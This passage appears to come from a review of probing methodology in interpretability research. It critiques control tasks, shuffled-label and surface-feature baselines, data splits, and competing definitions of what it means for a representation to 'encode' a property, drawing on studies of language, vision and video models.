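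Other baselines are just as narrow. In Sun and Kazakov's tool-call experiment, for example, a shuffled-label baseline did not show how much the probe could have scored from the positions of the calls alone. Anyone designing a control therefore has to decide which shortcut is most plausible for the task.

### Two kinds of random label

Researchers use the term "control task" for two procedures that measure different things. Hewitt and Liang gave each word type one random label, so what a probe memorised in training still helped on the test text. Many later studies give each example its own random label or shuffle the real labels among the examples, so nothing a probe memorises helps on the test data.

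Suppose a text has two equally common tags, and every test word also appears in the training text. One probe has stored a list of words with their usual tags. A second probe uses a simple pattern in the vectors and can store very little. Both tag 90% of the test words correctly. The table shows the percentage of each kind of random label that each probe would predict correctly. The 60% is invented, and the other control accuracies follow from the design.

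| Probe | Real tags | One label per word type | Selectivity | One label per token | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores a word list | 90 | 100 | −10 | 50 | 40 |
| Uses a simple pattern | 90 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 40 |

If each token gets its own label, each new "cat" is equally likely to have either label, so the word list is useless and the control no longer distinguishes the two probes.

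This holds for any probe. If a test example's random label Z is independent of everything the probe has seen, the chance of a correct guess is

Σ P(guess = k) × P(Z = k).

When K labels are equally common, every P(Z = k) is 1/K, so the sum is also 1/K, however large the probe is. Selectivity is then accuracy above chance. Such a control cannot measure a probe's capacity to memorise, but it can still expose a faulty evaluation, because a score well above chance would mean that something about the labels had leaked into the test data.

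Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, use it for that purpose anyway. They studied five versions of a vision-language model that generates internal vectors, called latent tokens, after processing an image and before answering. They trained linear probes to predict the correct letter for 191 multiple-choice questions from either the state that produces the answer or a latent token. For the control, they assigned each question a fixed random letter. This resembles giving each word type a fixed label, except that words recur in a text and these questions do not. Each question is in only one of five folds, so a probe is never trained on a test question's random letter.

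Each probe trained on about 153 questions, with 2,048 numbers per question. A linear probe can generally fit any labelling of so few points in so many dimensions, so it could memorise all the training letters and still do no better than chance on the test questions. Zhang and colleagues report a selectivity of more than 25 points at the answer-producing state for every version and conclude that the result is not an artefact of the probe, but this control was very unlikely to reveal an artefact even if there was one.

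The two sets of labels also have different chance levels. The correct answer is A for 71 of the 191 questions, so always guessing A scores 37.2%, while the random letters are evenly distributed, so chance is 25%. A probe that ignored its input could therefore have a selectivity of about 12 points. The same paper includes a more demanding comparison, a probe on the average of the question's token vectors. The probes on the answer-producing state beat it by only 2.7 to 14.7 points. For three of the five versions the margin is less than five points, which is within the noise for so few questions. The paper's main contrast, that the answer is much easier to read at the answer-producing state than in the latent token, doesn't depend on the control, because both probes predict the same real answers.

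A baseline that uses only surface features of the text can reveal much more than shuffling the labels. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed five language models for five judgements about characters in short stories, such as whether a character acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent harm. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance for all five models. They also trained a classifier on weighted word counts from the story. They report that the probes beat this classifier at most layers in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models, but they do not report this for the two smallest models, where the words of the story may account for much of the probe's success.

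### Shuffling labels within groups

A shuffle is more informative if it leaves the suspected shortcut intact. Mehrafarin and Konstas used such a shuffle to test whether their probes relied on a state's position in a chain of reasoning. Copying a state into a direct-answer run produces the right answer more often when the state comes from early in the chain, so the probes could infer a state's position and predict the usual success rate for that position.

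One control gives each position a fixed random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's exact success rate but randomizes which questions succeed. The table shows mean AUROC over 25 tasks, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Selectivity | Qwen 2.5 7B | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | – | 0.796 | – |
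| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.599 | 0.197 |
| Real labels shuffled within positions | 0.552 | 0.284 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The shuffle within positions is the better test because it estimates what a probe could score from position alone. That score is barely above 0.5, so position explains little of the average result. The random label per position measures how well a probe can identify the position, which might be easy even if position hardly affected success. The lower selectivity against that control therefore doesn't indicate a stronger shortcut.

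Some individual results differ from the averages. On multistep arithmetic with LLaMA, the probe's AUROC is 0.879 and its selectivity against the shuffle is 0.180, so the control must have reached 0.699. Position alone could account for more than half of the probe's lead over guessing on that task. On causal judgement with Qwen, the probe scores 0.524, close to guessing, but its selectivity is still positive because the control happened to score 0.482. Selectivity alone would not reveal how poorly the probe performed. Mehrafarin and Konstas acknowledge that the label is not decodable there, yet they include this probe among the 50 with positive selectivity.

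They also keep all the states from a question in one fold, so a probe cannot succeed by recognising a chain from its training data. But if most states from easy questions succeed, a probe could still score well by detecting the question's difficulty, without distinguishing useful from useless states within a chain. Comparing states at the same position does not rule this out, because each of those states comes from a different question. Shuffling the labels within each question's chain would test for it, because each question would keep its own success rate.

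Another of their experiments suggests that difficulty does not explain everything. When they turned LLaMA's direct-answer state toward the average of a question's successful states, mean accuracy rose from 46% to 80%. Turning it toward the average of the failed states from the same chain lowered accuracy to 9%. States within a chain therefore differ in a way that affects the answer, although they had sorted the states by much the same outcome.

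A control can also become uninformative when the experiment changes. When Mehrafarin and Konstas tested whether a probe trained on one task works on another, they dropped the control with one random label per position. One task's arbitrary labels are unrelated to another's, so that control would score near 0.5 whatever the probe had learned. The shuffle within positions could still have scored higher, because success rates might follow a similar pattern in both tasks. The shuffle scored 0.518 for LLaMA and 0.507 for Qwen, compared with 0.663 and 0.630 for the real probes.

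### Keeping related examples apart

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* trains probes to predict how often a letter occurs in a word, such as the number of p's in "apple". It uses no random labels and relies instead on splitting the data so that no word appears in both training and test. In its tests on single tokens, no token appears in both either. The probes score above 80% at most layers when they read the word's last token, and above 90% in early layers of one model when they read individual tokens.

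Besides the split, the paper gives two reasons for not using a control task. A token's identity alone does not reveal its letters, and a linear probe without a bias term has very little capacity. The argument from the split is sound, because if each word type were given a random label, any probe would perform at chance on new words. Like Ray Choudhury and Kalra's filtered tests, the split also rules out some of the explanations that an untrained encoder would rule out.

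The choice of probe adds much less. Dropping the bias removes only one parameter for each possible count, and the linear probe on ELMo still learned 71% of Hewitt and Liang's random labels.

However, the split treats "apple" and "apples" as unrelated words. Both contain two p's, and the network probably gives them similar vectors, so a probe that had memorised one could get the other right. Different words can also share a token. If "happiness" and "kindness" both end in the token "ness", a probe could learn from one that the other has at least two s's. Longer words also tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe could beat chance by reading length. These shortcuts seem unlikely to produce accuracies of 80% or 90% alone, but neither the split nor the linear probe excludes them. Keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split would remove the shortcut between related forms,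 and a classifier given only the word's length would measure how much length contributes.

Yu and colleagues use a stricter split for part of their data. They wrote some of their stories from 11 templates covering eight types of scenario, and they test each probe on a type missing from its training data, so it cannot succeed by recognising a familiar plot. For stories based on real social media posts, they use ten random folds. Each of those stories comes with one question about responsibility and one about blame, both concerning the same character. If the two questions landed in different folds, a probe could be trained and tested on almost the same story with the same labels.

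### Baselines that cannot fail

Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, distinguish baselines that must score 0.500 by construction from baselines that could do well. They probe video-language models for whether a clip already contains the evidence needed to answer a question, using labels based on when the evidence appears. Before the first layer, the final prompt token has the same vector for every clip, so a probe on it cannot tell the clips apart. Ben-Ami and colleagues report this baseline but warn that it "cannot fail" and is not evidence on its own. A probe on the image vectors before the first layer is a real test, because clips with and without the evidence show different pictures.

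Elapsed time was the most serious shortcut. In one dataset, when all the clips without the evidence came from before it appeared, a classifier given only the time had an AUROC of 0.950, higher than the probe's 0.919. When Ben-Ami and colleagues also drew clips without the evidence from after it, the time-only classifier's AUROC fell to 0.527, while the probe's fell only to 0.874. As in the tool-call experiment, shuffling the labels would not have revealed the problem.

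Time is harder to control for when every clip starts at the beginning of the video and each runs longer than the last, because longer clips are more likely to include the evidence. The table compares the probe's AUROC of 0.827 on one such dataset with five baselines.

| Baseline | AUROC | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 | 0.327 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.578 | 0.249 |
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.622 | 0.205 |
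| Image vectors before the first layer | 0.651 | 0.176 |
| Elapsed time | 0.722 | 0.105 |

The probe's lead over guessing is three times its lead over the elapsed-time baseline. Even a control probe trained on shuffled labels does better than guessing, because Ben-Ami and colleagues shuffled the labels within groups. This preserves the differences between video sources in the share of clips with the evidence, so the control probe can identify a clip's source and predict that source's usual share.

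In the main results table, the probe beats the shuffled-label, confidence and image-vector baselines by at least 0.133 on every dataset. The table omits the elapsed-time baseline, which reduces the probe's lead to between 0.094 and 0.105 on three datasets with growing clips.

A stronger test paired two questions with two clips from the same video, so that each clip contained the evidence for only one of the questions. Every clip then counts once as having the evidence and once as lacking it. Any measure that ignores the question, such as elapsed time, brightness or motion, must score exactly 0.500, so the design rules out all such shortcuts, including ones nobody thought to list. The probe scored 0.727, but it could still be using a simpler match between question and clip, such as whether the clip shows an object mentioned in the question.

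This guarantee depends on keeping both uses of a clip in the same fold. In a related experiment with artificially coloured objects, the two uses fell in different folds, and a probe on the image vectors scored 0.069, which is as far from the chance score of 0.5 as 0.931 is. The probe had probably been trained on the same frames with the opposite label, so it confidently predicted the wrong one.

### One standard control or one for each task

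The argument for a standard control is that it would make studies comparable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports recent calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims in interpretability research and proposes a common framework for evaluating them. A standard control would also prevent researchers from choosing whichever one makes their probe look best. Mehrafarin and Konstas got selectivities of 0.221 and 0.284 for the same LLaMA probes, depending on the control. They could have reported only one, and were right to publish both.

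A standard control can't be relevant to every task, because no single shortcut matters in all of them. A control for word type is of little use when probing states in a chain of reasoning, and a control for position in the chain doesn't apply to video clips. Researchers can shuffle labels across all examples in almost any task, but comparing studies by that control amounts to comparing their accuracy above chance.

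A control built for the task tests the explanation that a sceptical reader would suspect. However, results from different controls can't be compared directly, because a selectivity of 0.284 in AUROC against position and one of 26 points in accuracy against word identity have no common scale. The researcher must also judge which shortcut matters, and a control for position does not account for question difficulty. Where researchers can measure the shortcut directly, they can use conditional probing to add it to the baseline without inventing new labels.

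Relevance should take priority over comparability, since a control that cannot fail provides no evidence, however many studies use it. Researchers can still make results partly comparable by standardising the procedure instead of the labels. They could publish each control's score beside the selectivity, and state what the random labels preserve and which examples the split keeps together.

Ben-Ami and colleagues already use a procedure like this. Before running a model, their software computes the AUROC with which each visible property of the input alone predicts the label. It rejects the dataset if any AUROC differs from 0.5 by more than a set amount, usually 0.10. The limit applies in both directions because a score of 0.428 is as informative as one of 0.572. The same check would work for word length or position in a chain. But it tests one property at a time, so it can miss a shortcut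 that combines several. It also has to exempt properties that the design cannot balance, such as elapsed time in growing clips.

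## What each baseline takes "encodes" to mean

Even if a control ruled out every shortcut, it would still be unclear what a probe's success means. A researcher who writes that a vector "encodes" part of speech may mean that the vector contains the information, that a simple probe can read it, or that the network relies on it. Belinkov found that probing papers often use words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them precisely. Much of the argument about baselines also comes from this ambiguity, because different baselines test different meanings of "encodes".

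### Five meanings and their measures

| Meaning | A representation encodes a property if | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Present at all | Knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the property, however hard it is to work out | Mutual information |
| Easy to extract | A limited probe can learn to predict the property from the vector | Usable information, description length |
| Gained through training | The property is easier to read than from the same network with random weights | Comparison with an untrained encoder |
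| Added beyond a baseline | The vector improves the predictions of a probe that already has the baseline | Conditional probing |
| Used by the network | Changing the information in the vector changes the network's output in the expected way | Intervention on the vector |

Selectivity is hard to place in the table. Hewitt and Liang meant it to indicate that a property is easy to extract, but it also rises when a word is harder to identify from its vector.

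The meanings overlap, because information must be present in the vector for a probe to extract it easily or for the network to use it. But information can be present even if it is hard to extract or the network doesn't use it. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) describes a problem that neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder might identify objects from activity in the retina, but that would not mean that the retina recognises objects.

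*Beyond Decodability* (2026) introduces an "encoding probe", which reverses the usual direction by predicting the vector from the properties. On wav2vec2, a model of spoken language, ordinary probes identify the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, after adjusting for unequal class sizes. These figures come from different tasks, so they do not show which property shapes the vectors more. An encoding probe measures how much each property helps to reconstruct the vector. This gives "encodes" another meaning, because a property could be perfectly readable from the vectors yet explain very little of their variation.

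### Hewitt's three boxes

In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt defends the view that knowledge depends on ease of extraction. He begins with descriptions of two prime numbers, an example he credits to Aaronson. The first is 2ᵏ − 1, for a *k* that makes this number prime, and the second is "the next prime" after it. Each description picks out exactly one number, but anyone can quickly write out the digits of the first, while finding the second may take a very long search. Hewitt feels that he knows only the first.

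He then imagines three boxes that receive 3SAT problems. A 3SAT problem is a logical formula made of clauses such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*", and a solution sets each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. A formula with *n* variables has 2ⁿ possible settings, and nobody knows a method that solves all such problems quickly, although checking a proposed solution is easy.

For every solvable problem, the gold box outputs a solution in ones and zeros. The unk box does the same but uses the words "blep" and "fren" instead of digits. A coin toss when the box was built decided which word means 1, and the user does not know the result. The id box outputs a different integer for each problem, with no other structure.

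Hewitt's intuition is that the gold box encodes 3SAT, the unk box encodes it nearly as well, and the id box doesn't encode it at all. The unk box needs a decoder that learns only one bit. A user could find that bit without labelled examples by trying both translations on a few problems and checking which gives correct answers. With the id box, the user has to solve each problem from scratch.

Mutual information does not separate the boxes. For a user who has the problem, none of them adds any, because the problem already determines whether a solution exists. (Hewitt says that the unk box's output alone is as informative as the problem, but a row of words does not show which formula it was meant to solve.)

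He argues that neural networks, like the unk box, have often done much of the work and stored the result in a code that someone still has to learn. His thesis is that a system knows whatever is easier to predict with it than without it. He accepts that a book also knows things in this sense.

One objection is that the network may never use this knowledge. Hewitt replies that because people now adapt one network to many tasks, they may never use its original outputs, and what they can easily extract from its vectors is worth knowing for its own sake. He grants that causal studies matter more to someone who relies on the original outputs. This is a good reply for an engineer who plans to build on the vectors, but it does not help a researcher who wants to explain why the network gave a particular answer.

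Another objection is that a network would seem to encode more whenever researchers invented a better extraction method. Hewitt offers two replies. The first accepts that what a network encodes depends on who is trying to extract it. The second is that the better method existed before anyone found it, so any experiment gives only a lower bound on what the network encodes.

The lower bound makes sense for a probe's score on the vectors themselves, but not for the comparison in Hewitt's thesis. If someone discovered a fast method for 3SAT, users could solve the problems without the gold box, so the box would no longer make solutions much easier to find. The thesis would then imply that the box knows less than before, even though nothing inside it had changed.

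If undiscovered methods count, there must also be a limit on which ones. For any finite set of problems, some table matches each of the id box's integers to its solution, and if that table counted as a method, the id box would seem to encode every solution. The probe family in Hewitt and colleagues' work sets this limit. Usable information is then a fixed quantity, and better training only brings the estimate closer to it.

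### Five cases on which the measures divide

The table applies the five measures to part-of-speech tagging. Its verdicts come from analyzing the definitions, not from experiments. They assume a simple probe, limited training data and, for conditional probing, a context-free word vector as the baseline.

| What the vector contains | Selectivity | Gain over an untrained encoder | Mutual information | Conditional probing | Description length |
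|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A unique number for the sentence, and the word's position | No | No | Yes, fully | No | No |
| The tag in an unknown code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The output of an untrained encoder | Partly | No, by definition | Yes, fully | Probably | Partly |
| The tags of exceptions only | Weakly | No | Partly | Yes | Weakly |
| A readable tag that the network never uses | Yes | Yes, if training made it easier to read | Yes | Yes | Yes |

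A sentence's number encodes the sentence's tags only under the mutual information definition. An unlimited decoder could recover the sentence from its number and then tag it. But a practical probe learns almost nothing from one sentence's number about the next, so Bob would need almost as many bits for the tags as if he had no vectors.

All five measures agree on the unknown code. The probe must learn from labels which symbol stands for which tag, but the list is short, and selectivity is high because the vector does not identify the word. None of the measures treats everything a probe learns as a fault.

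The measures differ most on an untrained encoder. It shows no gain when the baseline is the same untrained encoder, but if it gives every input a different vector, it holds as much information as a trained one. Zhang and Bowman's untrained encoder beat the lookup table by 3.9 points, so such an encoder would probably also add some information to a word vector. The code length for Voita and Titov's partly random ELMo fell between those for the embedding layer and the trained layer, so the last column says "partly".

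For the exceptions-only vector, suppose one word in ten is an exception and guessing the most common tag is right for 15% of the others. A probe would score 10 + 0.9 × 15 = 23.5% on the real tags. It would score about 15% on the random labels, because the vectors do not identify words, so its selectivity would be about 8.5 points. Its score on the real tags would be about 70 points below the 93.8% of Zhang and Bowman's untrained encoder. Conditional probing would count the vector as supplying all the information about the tag that the word itself does not.

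No entry in the last row is "no", because none of the five measures depends on what the network does with the vector. A researcher who takes "encodes" to mean "is used by the network" needs another kind of evidence.

### A probe shaped like the component that reads the vector

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel and colleagues propose that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the representation, since that component's design limits what the network can take from it. The probe then measures what the component could extract, which comes closer to measuring what the network uses.

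The attention head that their probe copies computes this score for words *i* and *j*:

α*ᵢⱼ* = (*Kr*ᵢ)ᵀ(*Qr*ⱼ),

where *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ are the words' vectors and *K* and *Q* are learned matrices. A softmax turns the scores into weights. The probe uses the same formula with new matrices. Its probability for a dependency tree is the product of the weights on the tree's links, divided by the sum of that product over all possible trees. Training adjusts *K* and *Q* to make the correct trees probable.

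In English, this probe extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT (89%) and 25.5 from RoBERTa (82%). It also extracted most of the information in Basque, Tamil and Turkish.

Earlier probes for syntax used one matrix, whereas an attention head uses two, *Q* and *K*. When Pimentel and colleagues set *K* equal to *Q* to imitate those probes, the best English result fell to 23 bits. With a single matrix, the score from "cat" to "saw" equals the score from "saw" to "cat", which makes it harder to represent which word is the syntactic head.

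Two older rules are special cases of this principle. Many networks end in a linear map followed by a softmax, so a probe that mirrors this step is linear. If a component can extract everything in the vector, the probe that mirrors it is in effect unrestricted and estimates mutual information. The choice between simple and complex probes therefore depends on which part of the network the researcher is studying.

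There is a practical limit at the powerful end. Pimentel and colleagues divide a probe's loss on test data into four parts:

test loss = H(T | R) + loss from restricting the family + loss from imperfect training + sampling error.

The restriction is a deliberate part of the principle. For a probe as large as the whole of BERT, imperfect training is expected to worsen the result more than the restriction does, so the result would mostly reflect how well the probe was trained.

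A head may extract less information than it could. The most it could extract may be higher than the 28.0 bits, because training may not have found the best probe of that shape. Individual BERT heads did not resemble syntax trees, but several might each use part of the information.

### When readable information is not used

Other experiments show that probe accuracy can be low where a model uses the information and high where it doesn't. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at the objects' positions with vectors from another image changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors at those positions, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

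In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), the network contained information that it failed to output. A probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of cases where the model had given a wrong one, compared with about 2% by chance.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a linear probe for true and false statements on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each vector into separate features, and ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random features. The probe had therefore found some features that the model uses,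 but its weights alone did not show which ones.

There is also evidence that readability and use are related. Belinkov cites Giulianelli and colleagues (2018), who used a probe to adjust a language model's vectors and improved its performance on tests of subject–verb agreement. He also cites Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property when its description length was short.

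### Why deleting one direction does not settle the matter

A common test of use is to delete the direction a linear probe relies on and see whether the network gets worse. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets a stricter standard. The deletion must reduce how much of the information later layers could decode by any plausible method, while leaving other properties roughly unchanged. The output must also get worse in the expected way. If the subject's grammatical number is removed from the model's representation of "the man with the children", the model should no longer reliably choose between "is" and "are". A switch to "was" would suggest that the deletion had damaged something else.

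*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why the common test falls short. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no answer *y* twice in its vector, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can still read the answer from the second. If later layers read the first number, the network fails even though the information is still there. If they read the second, the network is unaffected even though it depends on the answer. So neither a large drop in performance nor the absence of one proves whether the network needs the information.

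Jiang tested small networks on three tasks: determining whether a string contains an odd number of ones, how deeply brackets are nested, and the result of a series of permutations. He deleted one direction from the vectors, then trained a new probe on them. In 58 of 60 runs, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. On the bracket task, a transformer lost almost a third of its accuracy while the new probe still scored 100%.

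He then kept deleting directions and retraining the probe until its accuracy fell to chance or he had removed 100 of the 128 dimensions. On the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, deleting one direction had reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Deleting many directions reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of network and task, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. Most of the networks that had seemed not to rely on the information therefore depended heavily on the deleted directions.

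By Jiang's own check, though, some of these larger drops do not prove that the network needs the information either. An LSTM on the odd-or-even task lost 96.5% of its accuracy above chance, but a new probe could still recover the answer with 85.9% accuracy. The result is clearer for Mamba-2, a more recent alternative to transformers. After about 66 deletions, a new probe scored 51.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance, and the network lost 97% of its accuracy above chance.

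In one run with the original Mamba, by contrast, the probe scored 51.4% after 23 deletions, but the network still solved the task. The answer may have survived in a nonlinear form that a linear probe cannot detect, so a harmless deletion does not show that the network solves the task without the property.

Allowing nonlinear forms brings back the dispute over probe families. Using flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm even to untrained language models. They also followed one model through training. It began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps, and linear maps tracked its performance more closely than flexible ones did. They are inclined to take this as support for linear maps but say they cannot justify the inference formally. Testing on new data helps, since the flexible map failed when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. Even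 so, a test of use needs some limit on the decoder's complexity, just as a probe does.

### Whether the dispute is verbal

The dispute is partly verbal, because part of it disappears once each side replaces "encodes" with its own definition. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) and Hewitt and colleagues can agree that a number identifying a sentence preserves all the information about its tags, and that no practical probe could read that information. They differ over whether to call this encoding. Code length and selectivity rank ELMo's two layers in opposite orders, but these rankings also stop conflicting once each side states what it means by "encodes".

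Ivanova and colleagues conclude that the research goal should determine the choice of probe. A researcher who only wants to know whether a property is predictable can use an unrestricted probe, while one who wants to know whether later layers could use the property needs a probe that imitates those layers. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how language models answer yes-or-no questions about causes, defines "encoded" explicitly. It counts an answer as encoded only if a linear probe recovers it, the same probe gives the opposite answer when a minimal change to the question reverses the causal direction, and two control probes stay at chance. Because this definition doesn't require the model to use the encoded answer, the study can measure how often a model encodes one answer and gives another.

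Researchers who define "encodes" in these ways can still disagree. Two who both mean "easy to extract" can rank representations differently because one limits the probe's size and the other its training data. Many choose linear probes, arguing that later layers read vectors linearly, but Ivanova and colleagues point out that most steps between layers are nonlinear. The architectural bottleneck principle gives a reason to choose one probe over another, but only after the researcher has picked a component of the model.

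It is also an open factual question whether simple probes are better at finding what networks use. Ivanova and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had shown this systematically. Lovering and colleagues' correlation supports it, but the weak overlap between the two rankings in Gemma shows that even a linear probe can give weight to many features that hardly affect the output. Researchers also disagree about how often networks store information nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model using a nonlinear representation of a causal variable. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite what they consider strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly.

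Philosophers disagree about what counts as use. Harding ties representation to a particular task, so a vector could represent part of speech when the network judges grammar but not when it answers questions about geography, even if a probe reads the tags equally well in both. Harding also requires that a vector can misrepresent. If BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" because it treats "waltzes" as a verb, then correcting the part of the vector that marks it as a verb should improve BERT's judgement. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes explanations less general, and it drops the misrepresentation requirement.
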